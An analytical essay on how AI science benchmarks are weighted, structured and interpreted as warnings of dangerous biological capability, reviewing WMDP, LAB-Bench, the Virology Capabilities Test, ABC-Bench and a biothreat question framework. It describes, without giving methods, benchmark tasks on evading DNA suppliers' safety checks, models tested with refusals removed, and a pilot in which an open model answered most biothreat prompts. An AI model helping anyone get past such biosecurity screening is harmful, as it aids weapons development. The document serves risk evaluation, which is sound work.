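Suppose a new model doubles the application score to 40% and matches the old one everywhere else. Its total rises by only 1.3 points, to 79.2%. Improving recall from 90% to about 92.2% would have raised the total equally, so someone who saw only the pooled score could not tell whether the new model had doubled its application score or learned a few more facts.

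Other ways of combining the same invented scores give quite different totals. The middle row assumes the model does equally well on every task within a level.

| What counts equally | Application at 20% | Application at 40% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 77.9% | 79.2% | 1.3 points |
| Every task | 64.6% | 67.4% | 2.8 points |
| Every level | 62.0% | 66.0% | 4.0 points |

None of these weightings reflects how much each level matters for danger. The number of questions at a level depends largely on how easy they were to produce, and recall questions were the easiest. Forecasters watching for a change in application should look at that level's score separately, and preferably at the individual tasks within it.

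Even a separate percentage for the application level depends on how the analyst converts marks, since much of that level is scored from 1 to 5. A mark of 3 becomes 60% if the analyst divides it by 5, but 50% if a mark of 1 counts as zero. The first method gives a worthless answer 20%.

### Questions regenerated for each test

Leaked answers can raise a score at any level. Feng and colleagues reworded old questions, which offers only limited protection. Part of SciEval is better protected. Alongside about 16,500 fixed questions, Sun and colleagues built a "dynamic" set of 2,890 that they can regenerate.

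Computer scripts generate the 890 physics questions from formulas. For example, a script for the area of a round cake tin could use a 20 cm tin in one version and a 23 cm tin in the next, so a model that had memorised the first answer would still have to work out the second. The 2,000 chemistry questions draw on facts about molecules in PubChem, a public database. They are less protected against memorisation, because the database entry may be in a model's training data even if the question is not.

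Sun and colleagues planned to update the dynamic set regularly while keeping one stable version for comparing models. The stable version can leak like any other fixed test, and a new version may be slightly harder or easier than the last.

Using new physics questions ruled out memorised answers, but scores still depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 26% when it had to answer directly, 18% when the testers told it to reason step by step, and 51% when they showed it three worked examples. The step-by-step instruction raised the score of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, from 22% to 47%.

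Question format also complicates the chemistry results. GPT-4 got 69% of the fixed chemistry questions right but gave an exactly correct answer to only 11% of the new ones. Nearly all the fixed questions gave options to choose from, while the new ones required the model to write out a molecular weight or a chemical structure. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the scores cannot show how much.

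The dynamic set has no biology questions, although most forecasts of dangerous capability concern biology. A script can generate endless new physics problems because a formula gives the right answer to each one. Questions such as why a biology experiment failed can't be answered by formula, so an expert usually has to write each new one and another expert has to check it.

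## Whether the levels are separate abilities in a fixed order

Forecasting danger from a benchmark score starts from the premise that recall, comprehension, reasoning and application are separate abilities, and that models master them in that order. These two claims are in tension, because the more separate two abilities are, the less we can infer about one from the other. Both can still be true, as they are of floating and swimming. Nearly everyone who can swim a length can also float, but many people can float and can't swim. A swimming teacher therefore learns something from testing each, and a child who can float is plausibly the next to learn to swim.

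If recall comes before application on a graded benchmark, many models should score high on recall and low on application, and very few should show the reverse. A forecaster also needs time between the two, because a high recall score gives no useful warning if application follows almost immediately.

### Bloom's order tested on students

Education researchers had the same doubt about Bloom's taxonomy and tried to settle it with students' test scores. If each category builds on the one before, scores in neighbouring categories should correlate more strongly than scores in distant ones. For example, a student's comprehension score should predict their application score better than their evaluation score.

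Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, looked for this pattern in the answers of high school students in Florida. They found a single sequence from knowledge through comprehension to application, but it branched above application. When they controlled for the students' general ability, many of the links between the upper categories weakened or vanished. Hill and McGaw (1981), in *Testing the Simplex Assumption Underlying Bloom's Taxonomy*, reanalysed earlier data with a newer statistical method. The order held up fairly well, but only when they left out the knowledge category. This result is awkward for graded AI benchmarks, which often have more questions on recall than on any other level.

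Seddon (1978) reviewed this research in *The Properties of Bloom's Taxonomy of Educational Objectives for the Cognitive Domain* and concluded that nobody had shown the order to be right or wrong. One reason was that judges often disagreed about which category a question belonged to.

A more recent experiment in *Retrieval Practice & Bloom's Taxonomy* (Agarwal, 2019) tested the order by varying what students practised. School and college students took quizzes on facts, quizzes with higher-order questions or a mixture, and were tested later. Practice with higher-order or mixed questions improved their higher-order scores, but practice with facts alone did not. Students may still need to learn some facts first, since they can't analyse a topic they know nothing about.

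There is even less reason to expect a fixed order in language models. Children learn arithmetic years before calculus, whereas a model's training text mixes definitions, worked solutions and expert arguments from the start.

### How item response theory separates ability from difficulty

A percentage score depends on both the test-taker and the questions. Psychologists developed item response theory to estimate the two separately, using the full record of who got which question right. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

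P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so b is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination (a) of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the question distinguishes better between the two models. If a is 0, every model has a 50% chance, so the question can't distinguish between models. Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter to account for guessing.

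The formula also shows how a single ability can look like separate abilities in a fixed order. Suppose recall questions have a difficulty of −1, application questions have a difficulty of 1, both depend on the same ability, and a is 1 for every question.

| Ability of the model | Recall | Application | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
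| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The recall and application questions in this table differ only in difficulty, though anyone who watched scores rise across a series of models would probably conclude that the models first learned facts and then learned to apply them. Recall scores do rise before application scores, so their rise could still serve as a warning, but easy and hard recall questions would have given the same warning without separate levels for recall and application.

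To find out whether application is a separate ability, an analyst has to compare models with the same recall score. If a single ability explains both scores, the models should also have about the same application score. If one model scores 50% on application and another scores 75%, on enough questions to rule out luck, a single ability doesn't explain the difference. ChemDFM is an example, since it did far better at generating molecules than its overall rank on SciKnowEval would suggest.

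Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that when item response theory is applied to AI models, its estimates are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included. For example, a difficulty of 1 estimated from 2024 models may not mean the same thing as a difficulty of 1 estimated from 2026 models.

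### The general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists call an ability such as scientific reasoning a construct, meaning that researchers can't measure it directly and have to infer it from test scores. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark predicts scores on history trivia as well as it predicts those on another mathematics benchmark, it is hard to argue that it measures mathematics in particular.

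The same checks apply to levels. For the level labels to be informative, a model's recall score on one benchmark should resemble its recall score on another more than it resembles its application score on either.

Researchers usually look for such patterns with factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, L contains the weights, or loadings, and e is the list of errors. If the scores and abilities are in standard units and the abilities are uncorrelated, the square of a benchmark's loading on an ability is the share of the benchmark's variation between models that the ability accounts for. For example, a loading of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation.

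Kearns reviews three analyses, all of which found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 language models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They still identified three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, although the statistical fit was poor and the sample small. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists recognise in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this grouping did not fit the data. A better fit came from a general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation, together with a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. Ruan and colleagues (2024) analysed the scores of 77 models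 on seven benchmarks and found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation.

This is the best evidence against treating levels as separate abilities, but the general factor may largely reflect the size of the models. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age. Similarly, models' scores on different tests may correlate because bigger models do better at almost everything. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, so something other than size accounted for most of it in their sample.

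Kearns built a statistical model to deal with this problem. In it, size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities influence the benchmark scores, with some error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard of language models better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than a method that uses size but doesn't allow for error. So several abilities can be found under the general factor. However, they came from varied language and reasoning tasks, and may not match the levels of a science benchmark.

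Model size matters to a forecaster even if it is only a common cause of gains at each level. As long as developers improve models mainly by making them bigger, separate abilities will rise together, and gains in recall will give little warning of gains in application. The levels become more informative when developers improve models in other ways.

### What the questions demand

Correlations between models don't show which abilities a model uses to answer a particular question. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, investigated this by deliberately damaging models. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then identified the parameters that mattered most for each ability, set about 1% of those in the relevant layers to zero, and tested the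 damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks.

They measured the effect as the fraction of the model's above-chance accuracy that the damage removed. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a model that falls from 75% to 55% after the damage has lost 20 of its 50 points above chance, so the impact is 0.4. A negative impact means the model improved.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, every benchmark depended on more than one ability. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how the things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depended mainly on analogy and inferring rules, and very little on recall. Removing an ability that a benchmark did not need sometimes raised the score. The study's four main findings come from three models of similar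 size.

The ten kinds of damage had different effects on a given benchmark. If these models had only one ability, the effects should have been much the same, so the differences are evidence that the abilities are partly separate, and also evidence against trusting a benchmark's label. However, the method is imprecise because parameters often serve several purposes. Models with seven or eight billion parameters may also be organised differently from the leading ones.

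Zhou and colleagues rated the questions instead of damaging the models. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much there is to get through, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each question is rated on every scale, whereas a graded benchmark would give it a single level. Naming the gas that makes dough rise would rate low on knowledge and 0 on logical reasoning, while finding out why a bakery's loaves are flat would require both.

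The team used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, after checking that its ratings agreed with people's. They then gave the questions to 15 models and worked out each model's ability on each scale from how its success fell as the demand rose. Such a profile can reveal failures that an average score conceals. In the team's example, a model with four abilities rated 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and the surplus in the third can't make up for it.

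Predictions based on the ratings were better than those from more opaque methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The team also found that many benchmarks didn't isolate the ability they were meant to test or covered too little of its range.

In their most relevant result, knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and the ability to understand other people's thinking rose in models that work through a problem at length before answering. Abilities with different causes can't be the same ability, and a developer can improve one while hardly changing the other. This fits the SciKnowEval result that OpenAI's o1 models improved at reasoning but little at recall.

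### Supplying the facts and seeing what remains

A model that fails a reasoning question may lack the facts or be unable to use them. Li and colleagues designed two tests to distinguish these failures.

To find questions that need more thought rather than more knowledge, they first gave all 15,567 questions in SciREAS, their reasoning benchmark, to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, once with little reasoning allowed and once with a lot. They kept the 1,260 questions that a model got wrong with little reasoning but right with more. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the extra reasoning probably made the difference. People who examined a sample of the wrong answers attributed 90% of them to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

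More reasoning raised GPT-5's score by only 3 points on the full collection but by 12 on the selected questions. Most of the questions in the full collection had already passed a manual check for multi-step reasoning, so a model could evidently answer many questions labeled "reasoning" without much of it.

The second test, KRUX, supplies the facts. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, first works through a question. A model then extracts general facts from that reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question or its answer, and the researchers put those facts before the question when they give it to a weaker model. If the weaker model now succeeds, it had lacked the facts or could not recall them, and if it still fails, the problem is its reasoning.

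Li and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama. They also trained versions of both on about 462,000 worked mathematics problems, which contained long chains of reasoning but no science lessons. The table gives the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Version of the model | Qwen | Llama |
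|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| Original, given the facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained on mathematics and given the facts | 53.5% | 53.8% |

Facts helped more than training in reasoning, and the two together helped slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (18 points compared with 16 for Qwen, and 26 compared with 23 for Llama). Knowledge and reasoning therefore made partly separate contributions. The mathematics training did not help Qwen on questions from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, which are closer to practical biology. Its score fell from 32% to 30% with that training and rose to 41% with the facts.

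The results complicate the idea that recall is the lowest level. When Li and colleagues tested the original Qwen model on facts that its mathematics-trained version had used for GPQA, it got 72% right and the trained version got 73%, so the training had added almost no knowledge. On another set of questions, MMLU-Pro, the original model scored 64% when given the trained version's facts and 59% when given its own. Learning to reason had apparently made the trained model better at recalling relevant facts while solving a problem. Direct recall questions do not test this skill because they specify which fact is needed.

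The gains may not come from knowledge alone. A list of relevant facts also identifies which facts to use, and choosing them is part of solving the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the list may make a question easier even for a model that had already learned everything on it.

### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this kind of choice directly. Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI and biological experiments, built the benchmark's 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision. An AI agent, a model that can work through files and use tools by itself, receives the records that existed at that point and must commit to a next step. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. FutureHouse's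 LAB-Bench, which Rodriques announced in *LAB-Bench* (2024), is a different benchmark.

Five agents attempted each task once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three met between 18% and 30%. Agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

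These comparisons avoid a problem in SciKnowEval, where the question format changes with the level. In LabBench, identifying and choosing are both parts of the same written answer, based on the same records, so multiple-choice guessing can't explain the gap between them.

Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task, which pointed to evidence GPT-6 Astra already had but did not give the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the experiment the laboratory wanted but ranked it second. The hint for this task was to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a factor that was present but had no causal role.

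GPT-6 Astra attempted each hinted task only once, so luck may have played a part, but it is very unlikely to explain all five successes. Even if the agent had a one-in-five chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without hints, it would get all five right only about once in 3,000 tries. The hints supplied no biology, so the earlier failures did not come from missing facts. But telling an agent where to look settles part of the decision, much as supplying the list of facts in KRUX completed part of the reasoning.

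There are other reasons to be cautious about the absolute scores. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, which pushes scores down. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose. The company offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them. None of this explains why agents did worse at choosing than at identifying, unless the rework removed more of the easy choices than the easy identifications.

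*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a benchmark for the part of the work at which Gamow's agents were strongest. Its 100 routine tasks require agents to interpret raw experimental data. Existing benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. OpenAI argues that such benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, with its failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but still fell short in places.

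A published figure and a raw image may both count as tests of comprehension or data analysis, but someone has already partly interpreted the published figure. A high score on published figures could therefore overstate how well an agent reads the results of a failed experiment. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) divides research into tasks instead of levels: interpreting incomplete evidence, reconciling conflicting results, designing experiments, troubleshooting and deciding what to do next. Most of these tasks need recall, reasoning and judgement together, so assigning each to one level would lose information.

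### One ability or several

The LabBench results also contain evidence for a single scale. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria and met the same 31. If each agent had met criteria at its own average rate, independently of the others, all five would have failed about 59 criteria and met only one. The same criteria are evidently hard for every agent, as item response theory would predict if one ability lay behind the scores and the criteria differed only in difficulty. Similar training could also produce this pattern, because agents that learn from much the same text may share the same weaknesses.

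Differences between the leading agents are small by comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on core decisions (52% to 43%) and lower on combining evidence (47% to 53%). There were 23 criteria for core decisions and 36 for combining evidence, so each difference amounts to about two criteria.

Larger differences appear elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a point of each other on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but Gemini was more than ten points ahead on a set of olympiad problems and o3 was clearly ahead on questions from LAB-Bench. A forecaster who assumed from their general science scores that the two models were equal would have been wrong about practical biology.

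One general ability probably accounts for most of the variation in scores when small and large models are compared together, and narrower abilities account for much of the rest. The narrower abilities matter most among leading models, which are similar in size and general skill. The experiments with mathematics training and supplied facts are stronger evidence for these narrower abilities than any correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and saw which scores changed.

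The fixed order has much less support. On IndustrialKnowEval, models scored higher on comprehension than on memory when the format was the same. In LabBench, GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the criteria for core decisions and 45% of those for reading quantities from data, but only 3% of the 70 criteria for designing experiments. All three could count as application or reasoning, depending on the scheme. Zhou and colleagues note that models can solve very hard university mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. A high score at an upper level therefore does not guarantee high scores at the levels below it.

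For early warning, this means a developer should directly test the ability it is worried about rather than wait for recall to saturate first. There is also no standard interval between levels, because a gain can come from a larger model, which takes months to build, or from new instructions, which take minutes to write. On one LabBench task, adding one sentence to the instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 20% to 75%.

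## Benchmarks of knowledge and skill that could be misused

To test a worrying ability directly, a developer first has to decide which ability to test. The second premise of the argument from scores to danger, that a benchmark tests what a dangerous project needs, depends on this choice. General science benchmarks may meet that condition only by luck. The makers of hazard benchmarks start from the harm, work out what someone would have to know or do to cause it, and write questions about the parts most people would fail at. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

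A benchmark can resemble misuse in its subject or in the kind of work it requires. A quiz about dangerous pathogens has a hazardous subject but is nothing like laboratory work, while a test of troubleshooting routine experiments is much closer to laboratory work but may have a harmless subject. The four benchmarks that appear most often in discussions of biological risk combine subject and type of work in different ways. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) classes WMDP as a test of what a model knows, and LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench as tests of what it can usefully do.

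### WMDP and LAB-Bench

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers wanted to help researchers develop "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Multiple-choice questions suit that purpose because a model that can't pick the right fact from a short list probably can't use it. A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model can use the fact, since many people could pass a quiz on engines without being able to repair one. Marshall and colleagues note that many researchers have nevertheless adopted WMDP's biology questions as a measure of how useful a model would be to someone with malicious aims.

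LAB-Bench is closer to real work but covers a less hazardous subject. One part of it, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can fix errors added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that anyone with harmful aims could look up the correct version.

By June 2025 both benchmarks were largely saturated. Ho and Berg found that on most public biology benchmarks, models had gone from scoring below human experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them. But the models' lead partly depended on the multiple-choice format. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score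 of 41% for that model, more than a year after the multiple-choice version had stopped being informative. GPT-6 Astra may still be better than a typical scientist, because 54% was a strong scientist's score.

OpenAI also built a test that avoids the objection about published procedures. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% on these 156 questions, while the scientist at the 80th percentile in a group of 12 scored 36%. The model therefore did better, relative to the experts, on procedures it could not have read than on well-known ones. We would expect the opposite if it were mainly remembering answers, although the two tests had different questions and experts.

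### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It measures how well a model can help troubleshoot practical work in a virology laboratory. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The virologists aimed for questions that people could not answer by searching the internet, and many depend on know-how that scientists rarely write down.

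Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time.

The scoring rule also explains the experts' low scores. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties. If a virologist judges each of a question's five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Experts could therefore average 22.1% while judging most statements correctly.

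The table shows how models have scored since the test came out. The last column gives the share of individual statements a test-taker would have to judge correctly to reach each score if every question had five independent statements. This column is only an illustration, because the real questions vary in length.

| Test-taker | Year | VCT score | Equivalent share of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
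| Virologists, own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% | 74% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | 90% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it would if each statement were marked separately. GPT-6 Astra's score is 2.6 times the experts' average, but on these assumptions it would judge 90% of statements correctly, while the experts would judge 74% correctly. That is still a big difference, since the model would make fewer than half as many mistakes.

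*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that when the test came out, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who took the test. The highest score SecureBio had recorded by September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's 57.8%. OpenAI's own run of the test gave 55.8%. The leading models score far above the experts but still get about four questions in ten wrong, so the test is not saturated.

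SecureBio has since made a second version, VCT-v2, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7%. Some questions in the original test depend on images, but *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of scientific AI, notes that the text-only questions are enough to show the main trends.

The VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, which makes it safer to share, but forecasters then have to assume that a model would do about as well on more dangerous subjects. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test partly checks this assumption, using the same design but concentrating on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, compared with 52.0% on the VCT and 56.2% on a similar test of ordinary molecular biology. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on it than on the VCT. The tests are not matched for difficulty, and only the VCT includes images, so these scores don't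 show that models are better at the more dangerous subject. But they are evidence that models don't lose their skill when the subject becomes sensitive.

### Epoch AI's case for the virology test

Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, mainly because it tests practical know-how relevant to working with animal viruses. WMDP tests textbook knowledge of hazardous subjects, and LAB-Bench tests practical tasks that use published information about biology in general. When Ho and Berg compared the three, models also had the most room left to improve on the VCT.

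The benchmark's difficulty for human experts adds to the case. If experts had scored 95%, the questions might have covered only what everyone in the field knows, and a model's success would show that it had learned the basics. Because specialists with internet access got most of the questions wrong, a model that gets most of them right can offer advice that many specialists could not. A low expert score can also result from unclear questions or errors in the answer key, but virologists reviewed each other's questions, and the models' steady progress suggests that most of the answers follow some consistent logic.

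Sceptics object that even the VCT leaves out the most important obstacles. One is the physical skill that people acquire by repeating a procedure. A model can describe a delicate procedure, but a person still has to carry it out. Another is infrastructure, since Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that the necessary laboratories are expensive to assemble and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. If these obstacles are what stop people, a model could score 100% on the VCT and add little risk. NTI made the same point about knowledge benchmarks in general.

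Ho and Berg accept that existing tests largely miss both obstacles, but doubt that either is decisive. In their reading, virologists do not rank physical skill far above other obstacles. Much unwritten know-how concerns judgement rather than dexterity, and the VCT covers some of this judgement. Many people also already have access to a suitable laboratory through their work, and they may lack only the kind of advice that the VCT measures.

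The disagreement is therefore partly about who the user is. A beginner with no laboratory faces every obstacle, and better advice removes only one of them. A trained biologist working in an unfamiliar field may already have the equipment and manual skill, so a high VCT score is stronger evidence of added risk from that person. A model's benchmark score is the same for every user, but whether the test covers what a dangerous project needs depends on the user.

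### ABC-Bench and tasks done by agents

Unlike the VCT, which tests a model's judgement, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) requires a finished piece of work. An AI agent receives software tools and a goal and works by itself, and a program checks the result. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues argue that a good hazard benchmark should draw its tasks from successive steps on a path to harm, because the results can then help estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. ABC-Bench covers three steps: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, redesigning fragments to evade DNA suppliers' safety checks, and writing code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Each task has up to ten variations.

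For comparison, the team recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience in industry. All of them had done molecular biology for at least a year and programmed in Python for at least two. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. The benchmark scores each task from 0 to 1.

| Task | Number of experts | Average expert score | Best models |
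|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | Perfect in all ten runs |
| Avoiding supplier checks | 13 | 0.22 | Weakest of the three tasks |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | Perfect in all ten runs |

Every model tested, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, did better than the median expert on every task. But SecureBio cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that all three tasks involved programming, where models most consistently outpaced people. The team corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code before scoring it, which removes part of the disadvantage, but a biologist who understood a task perfectly could still lose marks for a programming mistake. SecureBio also doubts that paid volunteers show what a strongly motivated person could do. The expert scores therefore probably understate what biologists know.

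The models did best where published instructions exist and worst on the one task that has none. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can apply established methods as well as experts but are weaker at solving new problems. This matches the two meanings of "application" in graded benchmarks, following a known procedure and devising one. The distinction affects how much danger a score implies. A model that follows published instructions mainly saves people time and training, since the instructions are already available to everyone, while a model that could reliably devise something unpublished would offer help they could not find elsewhere. SecureBio therefore suggests that the task without published instructions may be more relevant to security.

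Later models have made progress on the task. On an advanced version, a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals scored 0.726, and a similar variant of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.728. GPT-6 Astra also produced the first answer to get full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts reviewed it and doubted its efficiency and reliability, so they could not tell whether it would be practical. A program had given the answer full marks, which shows that automatic marking can overlook things that matter to someone carrying out the work.

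The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, wrote the code, while a person told it where the materials were and passed on any error messages. The robot assembled the supplier's test DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it did not always check its work there, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message and could correct the code. Simulation scores can therefore be too low as well as too high.

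The experiment partly answers the objection about physical skill, because a robot did most of the work that would otherwise need manual skill. It does less to answer the objection about infrastructure, since the team had to supply the robot, the kit and the assistant. SecureBio says ABC-Bench covers a small part of what an attack would require, and does not take the results as proof that AI has made weapons easier to develop. The tasks also have a fixed goal, so they do not test whether an agent can decide what to do next, the skill at which agents were weakest in Gamow Labs' LabBench.

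The table compares the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Purpose | Size and format | Models compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Help remove hazardous knowledge from models | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, multiple choice | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| LAB-Bench | Measure usefulness in biological research | More than 2,400 questions, multiple choice | Largely saturated by June 2025, but 41% against 54% for a strong expert on written troubleshooting answers in 2026 |
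| Virology Capabilities Test | Measure practical help with virology that could be misused | 322 questions, select all true statements | 43.8% against 22.1% in 2025, and 57.8% by September 2026 |
| ABC-Bench | Measure agents' ability to complete steps on a path to harm | Three tasks with up to ten variations each | Every model above the median expert on every task in 2026 |

Scores are not comparable between rows. GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% on the VCT is a better result, relative to experts, than its 41% on the written ProtocolQA questions, but the size of the lead depends on the marking rule and on which experts took part. Still, as the tests came closer to real work, experts scored lower and the models kept their lead on most of the tests, at least for work that can be done on a computer.

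### Questions organised by threat and by user

All four benchmarks measure whether a model gets things right. The framework in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what an attacker would be trying to do. It divides the threat into broad categories, then elements, then tasks, with questions written for the tasks. The first version covers only bacteria. Its nine categories run from deciding to seek a weapon to using it, and include planning and secrecy as well as biology. The framework also allows for users with different levels of skill.

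Both features address weaknesses in the usual tests. A benchmark that contains only biology questions can't measure help with the non-biological parts of a plan. Skill matters because the same answer can be useless both to an expert who already knows it and to a beginner who can't follow it. The team also argues that testing with harmless stand-ins can give misleading results. Much has been written about the history of certain pathogens as weapons and relatively little about handling them, so a model's knowledge of them may differ from its knowledge of ordinary bacteria.

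The questions are meant to detect help that people could not easily get elsewhere. The team kept questions that are hard to answer with an ordinary internet search, for instance because the information is scattered or the search results are wrong. The benchmark therefore includes a rough comparison with existing tools, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong lacks.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 1,010 prompts and one unnamed open model. The pilot was set up to keep refusals low, and the model refused only 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts in biology, biosecurity and the covert operations of terrorists and states then rated 942 answers. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and how hazardous it would be if made public. The team used a cautious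 threshold of 6 and a more tolerant one of 8.

| Rating | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

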